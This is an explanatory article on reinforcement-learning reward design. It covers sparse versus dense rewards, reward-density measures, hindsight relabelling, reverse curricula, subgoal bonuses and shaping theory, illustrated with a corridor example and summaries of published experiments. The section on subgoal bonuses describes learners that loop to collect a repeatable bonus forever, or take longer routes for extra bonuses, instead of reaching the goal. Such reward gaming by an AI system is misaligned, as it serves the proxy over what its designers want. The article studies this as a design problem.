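# Sparse and dense rewards, reward shaping and reward normalisation in reinforcement learning

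## What rewards are and what makes them sparse or dense

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Unlike in supervised learning, where a program studies labelled examples, nobody shows it the correct decision. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go, move robot arms and steer simulated cars, and since 2022 it has played a large part in training language models. In each case somebody had to decide whether to reward the system only for reaching the goal or also for steps along the way, and how large the rewards should be. These choices affect how quickly the system learns, and sometimes what it learns to do.

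### The learning loop

The learner, often called the agent, interacts with its environment in discrete steps. At each step, it observes the state (a description of the current situation) and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may fix one action per state or assign each action a probability.

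In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, and its goal is cell 10. The state is the robot's cell number, and the actions are a step left and a step right. If the robot steps left from cell 0, it hits the wall and stays in cell 0. It receives a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step.

An episode is one run from start to finish. The corridor episode ends at the goal because cell 10 is a terminal state, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) defines as a state that leads only back to itself, with reward 0. An episode can also stop because of a time limit. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, trained teams of agents on a grid crossed by coloured laser beams. An agent that walks into a beam of the wrong colour dies, which ends the episode in a terminal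 state. A cap of 78 steps also stops episodes in which the agents are alive and might still have reached the exit. A learner that treats the two endings alike will underestimate the value of the states it is in when it reaches the time limit.

### Return, value and advantage

The learner tries to make its return large. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

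Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Set it at 0.99 for the corridor. A robot that walks straight to the goal receives nine zeros and then a 1, and the tenth reward carries the weight 0.99⁹, so the return is about 0.914. A robot that steps back once on the way arrives on the twelfth step and collects 0.99¹¹, about 0.895. The payment at the goal is the same in both cases; discounting alone makes the direct walk better. (Some worked examples, Murphy's among them, apply the discount one more time. That multiplies every return in the corridor by 0.99 and changes no comparison.)

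Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step, so a learner with γ = 0.99 plans as if it had about 100 steps left. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the robot would have no reason to prefer moving right over moving left until it reached cell 9.

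Since chance may enter both the policy and the environment, learners work with expected returns. The value function V gives the expected return from a state s when the learner follows its policy, and the action value Q gives the expected return when the learner first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. Suppose the robot stands in cell 5 and its policy is to walk right. Then V is 0.99⁴, or 0.961. A step left would delay arrival by two steps, so Q is 0.99⁶, or 0.941, and the advantage is about −0.019. A wrong turn in the middle of the corridor reduces the return only slightly, but the learner still has to detect the difference.

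Learning algorithms use the reward in two main ways. A value-based learner such as Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, and it mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy directly. The classic example is REINFORCE, which *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses. REINFORCE tries actions with some randomness, then shifts its policy towards them in proportion to the return. Many later versions use the advantage instead of the return, so an action becomes more likely only if it did better than average. Neither kind of learner learns much from an episode without any reward. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at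 zero leaves them at zero, and REINFORCE multiplies its adjustment by zero.

### The reward and the task metric

The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about. It need not be the number that the learner receives. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to turn a crystal in an X-ray beam until one of its symmetry axes lay within five degrees of the beam. They judged the program by how often it succeeded and how many rotations it needed. The reward at step t was

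100 × (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t)

where d is the angle to the nearest target orientation, and the program earned a further 100 for getting there within fifty steps. A physicist with a crystal to align has no interest in the total of these payments. They exist for the sake of the learner.

In the simplest arrangement, the return and the metric would coincide, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend keeping them as close as possible in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They summarise the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". But they judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed on reinforcement learning for driving rewarded behaviour thought to lead to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such rewards are tempting because much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes known only at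 its end, after minutes or hours, and it is hard to work out which of thousands of steering decisions deserves the credit.

Designers may have reasons besides delay to train a learner on a reward other than their own. The learner may be unable to represent the ideal policy, and then training it on the designer's reward may not produce the best result as measured by that reward. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a line of research, called optimal reward design, that looks for the reward that leads a limited learner to do best on the designer's measure. The designer may also observe things that the learner cannot. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this case formally by separating the agent who holds the goal from the agent who pursues it.

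Finally, designers often cannot write down what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. This seems the right way to treat most of the rewards discussed here, including the simple ones.

### Sparse, dense, intermediate and shaping rewards

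The corridor reward is sparse because it takes the same base value on almost every step and differs only at the goal or another rare event. A dense reward gives the learner information about its progress on most steps. For example, the reward would be dense if the robot received 0.1 for each step towards the goal and −0.1 for each step away. Where distance is hard to define, designers may use another measure of similarity to the goal. Murphy gives the example of a goal described in a sentence, with a reward that rises as the camera image becomes more similar to the description, as measured by a model trained on both images and text.

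An intermediate reward is a reward for reaching a subgoal or making progress before the final goal, such as 0.2 the first time the robot enters cell 5. Adding one such reward leaves the reward sparse, but adding one in every cell would not. A shaping reward is one that the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning, so the learner receives the sum of the two. The same intermediate reward can be either shaping or part of the task: the 0.2 in cell 5 is shaping if the designer cares only about cell 10, but it belongs to the task if the robot has a parcel to drop there. If nobody has written down the task reward separately, it can be impossible to tell which kind a reward is, and Knox and colleagues called two further driving papers in their survey arguable cases.

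Vastola and Rajan distinguish two kinds of sparse reward. A reward is spatially sparse when few actions earn much of it, and temporally sparse when it comes only after a long sequence of actions. Throwing a dart at a tiny target is spatially but not temporally sparse, because nearly every throw misses but the result is known at once. A board game scored only as a win or a loss is temporally sparse, even for a player who wins half the time.

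Molinghen and Lenaerts offer a formal measure. They draw the task as a graph in which each state is a point and each possible transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) is an arrow. The base reward is the amount that most transitions pay, typically zero. If E is the set of all transitions and E⁺ the set of those that pay more than the base reward, the reward density is

D = |E⁺| / |E|

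and the reward is sparse when D is above zero but far below 1. They set no threshold, so the measure is better suited to comparing tasks than to classifying them. The corridor has ten non-terminal cells with two actions each, which makes 20 transitions. Only the step from cell 9 into the goal pays, so D = 1/20, or 0.05. Molinghen and Lenaerts work through a small grid with 101 transitions, three of which lead to the exit, and get 3/101, about 0.03.

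The measure counts each possible transition once, but a learner does not encounter all transitions equally often. A robot that picks left or right at random in the corridor needs 110 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, so one in 110 of its transitions is rewarded, compared with the measured density of one in 20. Higher density also does not mean an easier task. Molinghen and Lenaerts deleted up to four unrewarded transitions from their grid, which raised the density slightly, to 3/97, and ran a random explorer in each version for 200,000 steps. It reached the exit less often as the density increased.

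A more serious problem is that the count does not show which behaviour is rewarded. A reward for every step away from the goal would cover nine of the 20 transitions, and a reward for every step towards it would cover ten. The densities are almost equal, but only the second reward would help the robot learn to reach the goal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a similar experiment. Agents had to discover an invisible path across a grid and remember it, since a false step sent them back to the start. With a reward for success alone, one type of memory network succeeded in 16% of test episodes. With an added reward for each new step along the path, it succeeded in 75%. With equally frequent but much smaller rewards for re-entering tiles the agent already knew, it succeeded in only 7%.

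That result is a good reason to define a dense reward by how much information it carries rather than by how often it is nonzero. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) measures a candidate reward's informativeness by letting the learner update its policy with that reward, then scoring the new policy on the underlying reward. Informativeness measured this way depends on the learner as well as the task, and it can change during training.

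### A hard case: minus one on every step

Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, including the one that reaches the goal. The reward for each step carries no information about direction, because in every cell it is the same for a step left and a step right. It would still count as dense if "dense" meant "non-zero", since it is never zero.

The formal measure works fairly well here because it compares rewards with the base reward, not with zero. The base reward is now −1, no transition gives more, and the density is 0. If the designer drops the penalty for the final step, the density becomes 1/20, the same as for the goal reward. A density of 0 is a little awkward, since Molinghen and Lenaerts require a sparse reward to have a density above zero, but the step penalty is not dense on any reading. Malegaonkar and colleagues propose a different test, which is in effect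 whether a learner that looked only at the next reward would already choose well. In the corridor, such a learner would have no preference between left and right at any point. Practitioners also call this kind of reward sparse, as Oppliger and colleagues do for an alternative reward they tried for their crystals, with a penalty of 1 per step and 100 on arrival.

In this corridor, the step penalty and the goal reward rank all policies in the same order, so the same policy is best under both. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the return of any walk under the penalty equals 99 times its return under the goal reward, minus 100. Under the penalty, a direct walk returns −9.56 and a walk with one step back returns −11.36. The shared ranking depends on the goal being the only way an episode can end. If an episode can end in some other way, a constant penalty per step can change which behaviour is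 best. Because the two rewards give returns on different scales, total reward can't be used to compare a learner trained on one with a learner trained on the other. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, avoided this problem by counting the steps on which the learner preferred the correct action.

They made that comparison in a corridor of 60 cells, and a Q-learner with the step penalty learned faster than one with the goal reward. If all the learner's estimates start at zero, each penalty lowers the estimate for the action just taken, so the learner next tries something it has tried less. The penalty therefore discourages returning to places already explored, even though it doesn't indicate where the goal is. How much this helps depends on the algorithm and its starting estimates. A reward that does indicate direction can speed up learning further. In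 the crystal experiment, the program learned faster with the angle-based reward than with the step penalty, although both versions performed equally well by the end of training.

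## Why a reward given only at the goal can be hard to learn from

A learner rewarded only at the goal must first reach it by chance at least once, which is the exploration problem. It must then work out which of its actions led there, which is the credit assignment problem. A task can be hard in one respect and easy in the other, and the two problems have different remedies.

### Finding the reward

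Suppose an untrained policy succeeds on each attempt with probability p. The first success then takes 1/p attempts on average, but about 37% of learners will still have had no success after that many. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3/p attempts.

Until then a policy-gradient learner gets no useful signal, since a return of zero produces no adjustment. A penalty of −1 per step with a time limit does not help, because all failed attempts have the same return and the adjustments cancel out on average. (Language models meet the same difficulty when every attempt at a problem fails.) Progress stays slow even after the first success. If success pays 1, the expected return is p itself, and the slope that the learner climbs is

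∇p = p × ∇log p

The factor p makes the average adjustment tiny while successes are rare.

Two tasks with equally sparse rewards can have enormously different values of p. Take a lock that opens after 20 correct binary choices in a row, where any wrong choice sends the learner back to the beginning. Opening the lock gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0. The lock has 20 states with two actions each, so one transition in 40 is rewarded. The corridor from the previous section would have the same reward density if it were 20 steps long instead of ten, because it would also have 40 transitions and one reward.

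Crossing the corridor at random takes an average of 110 steps when it is 10 steps long and 420 when it is 20. A learner that guesses at random opens the lock about once in 2²⁰ attempts, or roughly a million. Each attempt lasts about two choices on average, so opening the lock takes about 2.1 million steps. The lock takes much longer because a wrong choice loses all progress, while a wrong step in the corridor loses only one cell.

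Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* that finding a rewarded sequence of actions becomes exponentially harder as tasks get longer. This is true of the lock, where each additional choice doubles the number of attempts, but not of the corridor, where doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of steps.

Vastola and Rajan found both kinds of growth in a model they could solve mathematically. Their learner chooses a series of velocities, and nearly all its reward depends on whether it ends up on a small target. The time REINFORCE needs rises exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the square of the learner's initial distance from the target, measured relative to the target's effective size. It does not rise with the number of time steps. Only the sum of the velocities matters in this model, so a later step can make up for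 an earlier error, much as in the corridor. The lock does not allow this. The result does not show that long tasks are easy in general, and Vastola and Rajan do not claim that it does.

### Working out which actions earned it

Assigning credit is harder in the corridor than in the other task. The first successful random walk contains, on average, 55 steps to the right and 55 to the left, counting those into the wall, and the reward doesn't show that the left steps were wasted. Shorter walks earn more only because of discounting, and REINFORCE has to compare many walks before it clearly favours stepping right. A Q-learner's first success changes only its estimate for stepping right from cell 9, and later updates then raise the estimates for earlier cells one cell at a time.

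In the lock example, all 20 choices in the one successful attempt are correct, so a learner that repeated them would solve the task.

In Vastola and Rajan's model, a late reward does comparatively little harm. The learner first learns to hit the target and then straightens its path, and the second phase converges quickly. However, their equations describe the average adjustment over a very large number of episodes, which removes the randomness of individual episodes. In practice, much of the difficulty of credit assignment comes from this randomness, because a good action often appears in a bad episode and vice versa, so the model probably understates the difficulty.

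### Subgoals that pay nothing

Molinghen and Lenaerts studied tasks with a bottleneck, a small set of transitions that every successful route must use. They say a bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of these transitions gives more than the base reward. In their laser grid, an agent can block a beam of its own colour by standing in it, which lets the others cross. The team must do this to finish but receives no reward for it. Agents receive 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit, and −1 for dying in a beam.

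Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five methods for 4 million steps on a map with four agents and three lasers. One was VDN, a standard method for teams that adds up a value estimate for each agent. Two others, MASER and HAVEN, look for subgoals automatically and had beaten VDN on a benchmark based on the game StarCraft. Neither did better than VDN on this map, and none of the five methods mastered it. When they added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, all the methods solved the map. They suggest that MASER and HAVEN can find a subgoal only if reaching it already earns a reward. The penalty for dying may also have contributed to the failures, since it gives agents a reason to stay away from lasers before they have learned the purpose of blocking them.

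Molinghen and Lenaerts ran a second experiment to isolate credit assignment. On a smaller map with two lasers, they gave the crossing reward either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. All five versions had the same reward density, but agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came. In their earlier experiment, random exploration did worse as density rose. Together, these results are good evidence that density alone does not measure difficulty.

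The difficulty depends on how likely the learner is to get through a bottleneck by chance, and how much of its progress it keeps when it fails. An unrewarded bottleneck does not necessarily make a task hard to learn. Every successful walk along the corridor includes a step from cell 4 to cell 5, which earns no reward, but a robot gets past it by wandering.

### When a goal reward is enough

Before training, a designer could estimate how hard a goal-only reward will be to learn from by running the untrained policy and counting how often it reaches the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* for the reward of −1 per step, which they call the minimum-time formulation.

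They first compared three versions of a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the guiding version, the arm lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target and received 1 for each step inside it. In the contact version, it received 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere. In the minimum-time version, it received −1 for each step until the fingertip was in the target and almost still. They trained 30 learners on each version with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores its experience and learns from random samples of it.

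Learning was fastest with the guiding reward and slowest and most erratic with the minimum-time reward. But the final policies trained on the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. When Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies matched those trained on the guiding reward in the easy task and beat them in the hard one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the minimum-time version also required the arm to stop and its episodes ended at the goal, while the other episodes always ran for 1,000 steps.

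If an episode ended when time ran out, the total penalty for a failed attempt could be no larger than the number of steps allowed. Vasan and colleagues instead moved the arm to a new starting position, kept the same target, let the penalties accumulate and added an extra penalty for each reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a learner that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. Because the episode lasts until the arm reaches the target, the designer can change the limit without changing the task. The limit still affects exploration, because a short one may leave too little time to reach the goal and a long one may leave the robot stuck where it learns little.

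From these simulations they derived a rule of thumb that learning should succeed if the untrained policy hits the goal at least ten times in 20,000 steps. The reasoning is that, at that rate, a memory of 100,000 steps contains about 50 hits, and about one in eight random samples of 256 steps includes a hit. In 20,000 steps, the untrained policy hits the goal about 180 times in the ten-step corridor, well above the threshold, but would average only about 0.01 hits in the lock.

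Vasan and colleagues then trained four real robots from camera images. They chose time limits with the rule in mind and ran each task five times.

| Robot | Goal | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 untrained steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | 3 s / 6 s / 30 s | 12.6 / 13.0 / 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | Move the fingertip to a red target on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
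| Create, a wheeled robot | Drive up to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | Face its charger at close range | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 |

All four learned their tasks. Vector was the slowest to learn, needing almost four and a half hours of experience at ten decisions a second. On the two arms, the final policies were slightly faster than policies trained on a guiding reward, and they held the target longer.

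These results show that a goal reward can be practical on real hardware, even without a demonstration. They support the rule in only one direction, because Vasan and colleagues set up the robot tasks so that random movement could reach the goal, and they did not test on robots how far below ten hits learning breaks down. The threshold also depends on the algorithm and the size of its memory. Later work on harder problems has kept the reward and changed other parts of the training. *DISCOVER* (2025), for example, also gives −1 for each step outside the goal, but it focuses on a single distant target and automatically selects other goals for the learner to practise on along the way.

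### Learning from failures by changing the goal

If the untrained policy almost never succeeds, a designer can keep the sparse reward and change the data the learner sees. The best-known way to do this is hindsight relabelling, from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The paper gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. The shot earns no reward, but the player can still learn from it that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

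The method trains a policy that takes both the state and a goal as input. It works as follows:

1. The learner picks a goal, attempts it and stores each step in memory with the reward for that goal.
2. It selects one or more states that it actually reached during the attempt.
3. It stores the same steps again as if each of those states had been the goal, and recalculates the rewards.
4. It trains on a random sample of the original and relabelled steps.

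Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the learner chooses but not what those actions do. A push that moved a box ten centimetres would have moved it the same distance under another goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a puzzle with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the learner receives −1 per step until the row matches a random target. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, so a learner that flips bits at random will practically never reach the target. A deep Q-network (a Q-learner that stores its estimates in a neural network) solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

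They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. When they tried simple distance-based rewards instead, it failed with or without relabelling. The best version added four or eight relabelled copies of each step, using states that the robot reached later in the same episode. With more copies, performance fell because the memory held too little of the original data. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the box's measured position.

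The method assumes that the task has many possible goals and that the designer can tell which goal any given state satisfies. The learner must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended relabelling to policy-gradient learners. With eight bits, ordinary policy gradients also found excellent policies. One hindsight version found them more than 400 batches sooner, but its policies later deteriorated. With 16 bits, relabelling made learning stable and efficient.

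Relabelling also requires failures to teach the learner something about the real goal. In the lock example, it could help if the learner saw how many choices it had got right. But if the lock looked the same after right and wrong choices, there would be no other goal to relabel with. Andrychowicz and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. When every target was in the air, they could train the pick-and-place policy only by starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table, where an unskilled robot can reach them.

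Relabelling is still used. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to coordinate up to eight robot arms on 40 reaching tasks in a shared workspace. Relabelling worked about as well as a carefully tuned shaping reward, so they used it instead. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios and colleagues (2025) added relabelling to a learner modelled on AlphaZero, the game-playing program that combines a neural network with search. They tested it on 50-bit puzzles, among other tasks, and the number of relabelled samples mattered most. The learner struggled with too few, but too many made it forget earlier experience and become unstable.

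### Starting near the goal

Starting the learner closer to the goal also makes success more likely. If it starts with 19 of the lock's 20 choices already made correctly, it has an even chance of opening the lock and needs two attempts on average. Once it has learned the last choice, it starts one choice earlier, and again only one choice is unknown. If a single success is enough to learn each choice, learning the whole lock takes about 40 attempts instead of a million.

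Training can start near the goal and gradually move away from it, an old idea that *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces to work by Asada and colleagues on "learning from easy missions". Florensa, Held and colleagues automated it in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method begins with one state in which the task is complete and takes short random walks from there to find nearby starting states. It trains the policy from those states, keeps the ones from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and takes new random walks from them. It also revisits some old starting states so that the policy does not forget them.

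In tests, a simulated arm had to fit a ring over a peg or turn a key in a lock. When training started from positions spread over the whole area, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and about 2% with the key, almost always from positions where the part was already nearly in place. With the reverse curriculum, the arm succeeded from a wide range of distant positions.

Vastola and Rajan's model helps explain why this works. When they matched the spread of the learner's random movements to its distance from the target, the chance of a hit stayed high, and learning time grew with the cube of the initial distance instead of exponentially. Learning time still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

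Florensa and colleagues assume that the designer can place the learner in any state, knows one goal state, and can get from the goal to the useful starting states by random actions. The first assumption is easy to meet in a simulator but often impossible to meet on a real robot. The third fails in practice for the 20-choice lock, because a random action just before the end either opens the lock or sends the learner back to the beginning. Random walks therefore won't find the states in between.

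Demonstrations can supply those states. A designer can also add demonstrations to the learner's memory or train a policy to imitate them, but Koprulu and colleagues point out that small errors in imitation compound until the learner reaches situations the expert never showed. Using demonstrations only as starting points avoids tying the learner to the expert's actions. *DiscoDemo* (2026) uses 20 demonstrations. Training on each one starts near its end, and the starting point moves back when at least nine of the ten most recent attempts from it have succeeded. Once the learner can succeed from the first state of half of the demonstrations, training switches to the task's ordinary starting positions. *FlashRFCL* (2026) also has a reverse and a forward phase, and uses a few demonstrations and a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

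Both the demonstrations and the schedule may be unnecessary. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, started simulated episodes from a fixed mixture of four situations: the arm away from the object, near it, holding it, and close to the goal. The policy learned to succeed from the near-goal states first and from more distant ones later, although nobody had ordered the states. It succeeded 95% of the time at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in a table leg and 90% at fitting a drawer. Three comparison methods, each with 100 demonstrations, made some progress on easier versions of the tasks but struggled when the starting positions varied widely.

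This approach needs a great deal of simulation. With fewer copies of the simulator running in parallel, the policy learned only the end of the task. Success in simulation also transferred unevenly to a real robot, where camera-based versions of the policies succeeded 85% of the time with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer. The reward was not purely sparse, since Yin and colleagues also rewarded the arm for approaching the object and for bringing it closer to its goal. Their experiments therefore do not show whether varied starting states would have been enough without these distance rewards.

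## When intermediate rewards speed up learning

The methods above keep the goal reward and change where the learner starts or what it remembers. A designer can also reward progress directly, usually with a one-time bonus for reaching a subgoal, a bonus the learner can earn repeatedly, or a reward at every step based on distance to the goal. A one-time bonus requires the designer to know which events lie on the way to the goal and the program to record which have already happened. A repeatable bonus needs no record, but the designer must work out how small it has to be. A distance reward requires a measurement at every step and good reason to think moving closer is real progress.

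### Bonuses for subgoals

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021), Zhai, Baek and colleagues worked out how much one-time bonuses help value iteration, a method that computes values from a complete description of the task. All values start at zero. In each sweep, the method resets every state's value to the highest available sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's value.

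In the corridor with a goal reward, the first sweep gives cell 9 a positive value, the second gives cell 8 one, and the tenth reaches cell 0. If the first visit to cell 5 also earns a bonus of 0.2, values spread backwards from both cell 5 and the goal, and cell 0 has a positive value after five sweeps. In general, intermediate rewards reduce the number of sweeps needed from the distance between start and goal to the longest gap between one rewarded state and the next. The position of the bonus therefore matters, since a single bonus in cell 2 leaves a gap of eight, while bonuses in cells 3 and 7 reduce the longest gap to four.

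The theorem assumes that each action always has the same effect, that every route passes through all subgoals in the same order, that the learner can reach each subgoal only once per episode, and that all bonuses are equal. Under these conditions, the resulting policy also takes the shortest path to the goal.

Sweeps measure computation on a known map, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find the subgoals by acting, and the saving in exploration can be much larger. A robot moving at random needs 30 steps on average to reach cell 5, compared with 110 to reach the goal. In the 20-choice lock, a learner choosing at random would earn a bonus for getting the first ten choices right about once in a thousand attempts. After mastering those ten, it would need about another thousand attempts to find the rest, compared with about a million to find all twenty without the bonus.

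Zhai and colleagues also trained 100 Q-learners on each of several small mazes. In a maze with a single path, reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and each of several marked squares gave a bonus of 1. After 36 training episodes, all 100 learners reached the goal with the bonuses, and ten reached it without them. In a maze with three routes through locked doors, picking up a key or opening a door gave a bonus of 2. After 40 episodes, 90 learners succeeded with these bonuses and three without. The learners without bonuses were catching up by episode 160, when 74 of them succeeded.

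Subgoal bonuses made a similar difference in phone apps. In *AppBuddy*, Shvo, Hu and colleagues (2021) used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, to train a program on 12 tasks, such as setting alarms and adding a Wi-Fi network. At each step the program picked one of up to 20 screen elements and one of four pieces of text, and even a perfect user needed up to 13 steps. For the Wi-Fi task, the program earned one-time bonuses for opening the Wi-Fi settings and then the screen for adding a network. Without such bonuses, its success rate was zero on most of the tasks. However, each task needed its own list of subgoals, a dependence that Shvo and colleagues called unfortunate.

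#### What a bonus can cost

If different routes pass different numbers of subgoals, the bonuses can lead the learner to choose a longer one. Zhai and colleagues showed this in a maze with four doors, where the shortest route took 12 steps and a longer one took 24 but passed more keys and doors. Q-learners learned the 24-step route when the reward for reaching the goal was 10, and the 12-step route when it was 1,000.

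The discount explains the difference. With γ = 0.9, arriving 12 steps later reduces the return by 2.25 if the goal reward is 10, and by 225 if it is 1,000. The extra bonuses on the long route total about 8 before discounting, which can outweigh a loss of 2.25 but not one of 225. Learners were still slow to find the short route with the larger goal reward. By episode 150, learners in both versions reached the goal almost every time, in about 23 steps. Those with the larger goal reward still took about 19 steps at episode 750 and came down to 13 only by episode 1,550.

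A more serious problem with a repeatable bonus is that the learner may do better by collecting it forever than by finishing. (The next section covers these reward loops.) In the corridor, a robot could collect the bonus every two steps by stepping out of cell 5 and back. With γ = 0.99, going on to the goal is better only if the bonus is below about 0.019, or a fiftieth of the goal reward. A bonus that small would still halve the number of sweeps in value iteration, since any positive bonus is enough to spread values backwards.

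Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable bonuses small relative to the goal reward, and they point out that the rewards used to train a program for the team battle game Dota 2 fit this advice. The program received a reward of 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 6 for events that can happen only once, such as destroying a particular tower or barracks. It received 0.006 for gaining gold.

### Estimates of the distance to the goal

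The designer can build distance into the reward by penalising the learner at each step for how far it is from the goal, or by rewarding it for how much closer that step brought it. In the corridor, either method lets a learner that looks only at the next reward choose correctly in every cell.

The designer's estimate is rarely this good. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how much a rough estimate of value can save. They assume that the designer supplies an estimate Ṽ for every state such that

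V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s)

where V* is the value under the best policy and β is a number of at least 1. The estimate may be too low, but never by more than a factor of β. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every episode has the same fixed length.

The learner starts with optimistic estimates and lowers them as it gathers experience. It caps its estimate for each state at βṼ and adds smaller exploration bonuses where Ṽ is small. Suppose an action is worth less than the current state's V* even when the next state is valued at βṼ. The learner's estimate for the best action stays at or above V*, so after enough tries the inferior action looks worse and the learner drops it. It also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions.

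The main result is an upper bound on regret, which is how far the learner's total return over T episodes falls short of the best policy's. For an ordinary learner of this kind, the bound grows with √(|S| × |A| × T), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Using the estimate Ṽ reduces |S| in this bound to the number of states that cannot be ruled out with Ṽ. Ruling out the other states adds a term that grows only with the logarithm of T.

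In the original corridor, every cell lies on the way to the goal, so there is no irrelevant region to rule out. Suppose the corridor also extends ten cells to the left of the start and the robot has exactly ten steps, so that one step left makes the goal unreachable. A designer who knows this can set Ṽ to zero on the left, and the learner will soon ignore those cells even if the estimates on the right are poor.

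Ruling out the left half is much harder if the robot has time to turn back. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, a first step to the left reduces the return by only about 2%, so the upper estimate βṼ for the first cell on the left would have to be within about 2% of the true value to rule that cell out. Rough estimates therefore save the most exploration where a mistake greatly reduces the return.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulated mazes, using estimates they made by multiplying each true value by a random factor. The estimates helped a great deal in a double corridor with the goal at one end, and much less in a single corridor. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning where only a few paths led to the goal.

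The learner uses Ṽ to limit its own estimates and guide exploration, while still optimising the original reward. The theorem shows how much the designer's knowledge can help, but its guarantee doesn't apply to an ordinary learner trained with an added distance reward.

### Why some dense rewards teach better than others

Two dense rewards can have the same best policy and still differ greatly in how quickly a learner finds it. Sowerby and colleagues explain this with two quantities. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If it is small, a small error in the learner's value estimates is enough to make it choose the wrong action. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor γ at which the reward still favours the intended policy. If it is low, the learner can choose well by looking only a few steps ahead.

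In cell 0 of the corridor, the action gap is about 0.009 under the goal reward and 0.904 under the penalty of −1 per step. The two gaps are comparable only if rewards have a fixed range, because multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the gap by ten.

To find rewards that do well on both measures, Sowerby and colleagues used a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. It takes the intended policy π⁺, the environment's discount factor γ and a lower one, γ̃. It then chooses the rewards R and a margin δ:

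maximise δ, subject to

Q(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ under both γ and γ̃

−1 ≤ R ≤ 1

The first constraint applies to every state s and every action a other than the intended one. The problem is linear because, once the policy is fixed, each value is a weighted sum of the rewards. Sowerby and colleagues could trade a larger gap against a shorter horizon by varying γ̃. In a small grid world, learning was fastest at an intermediate γ̃.

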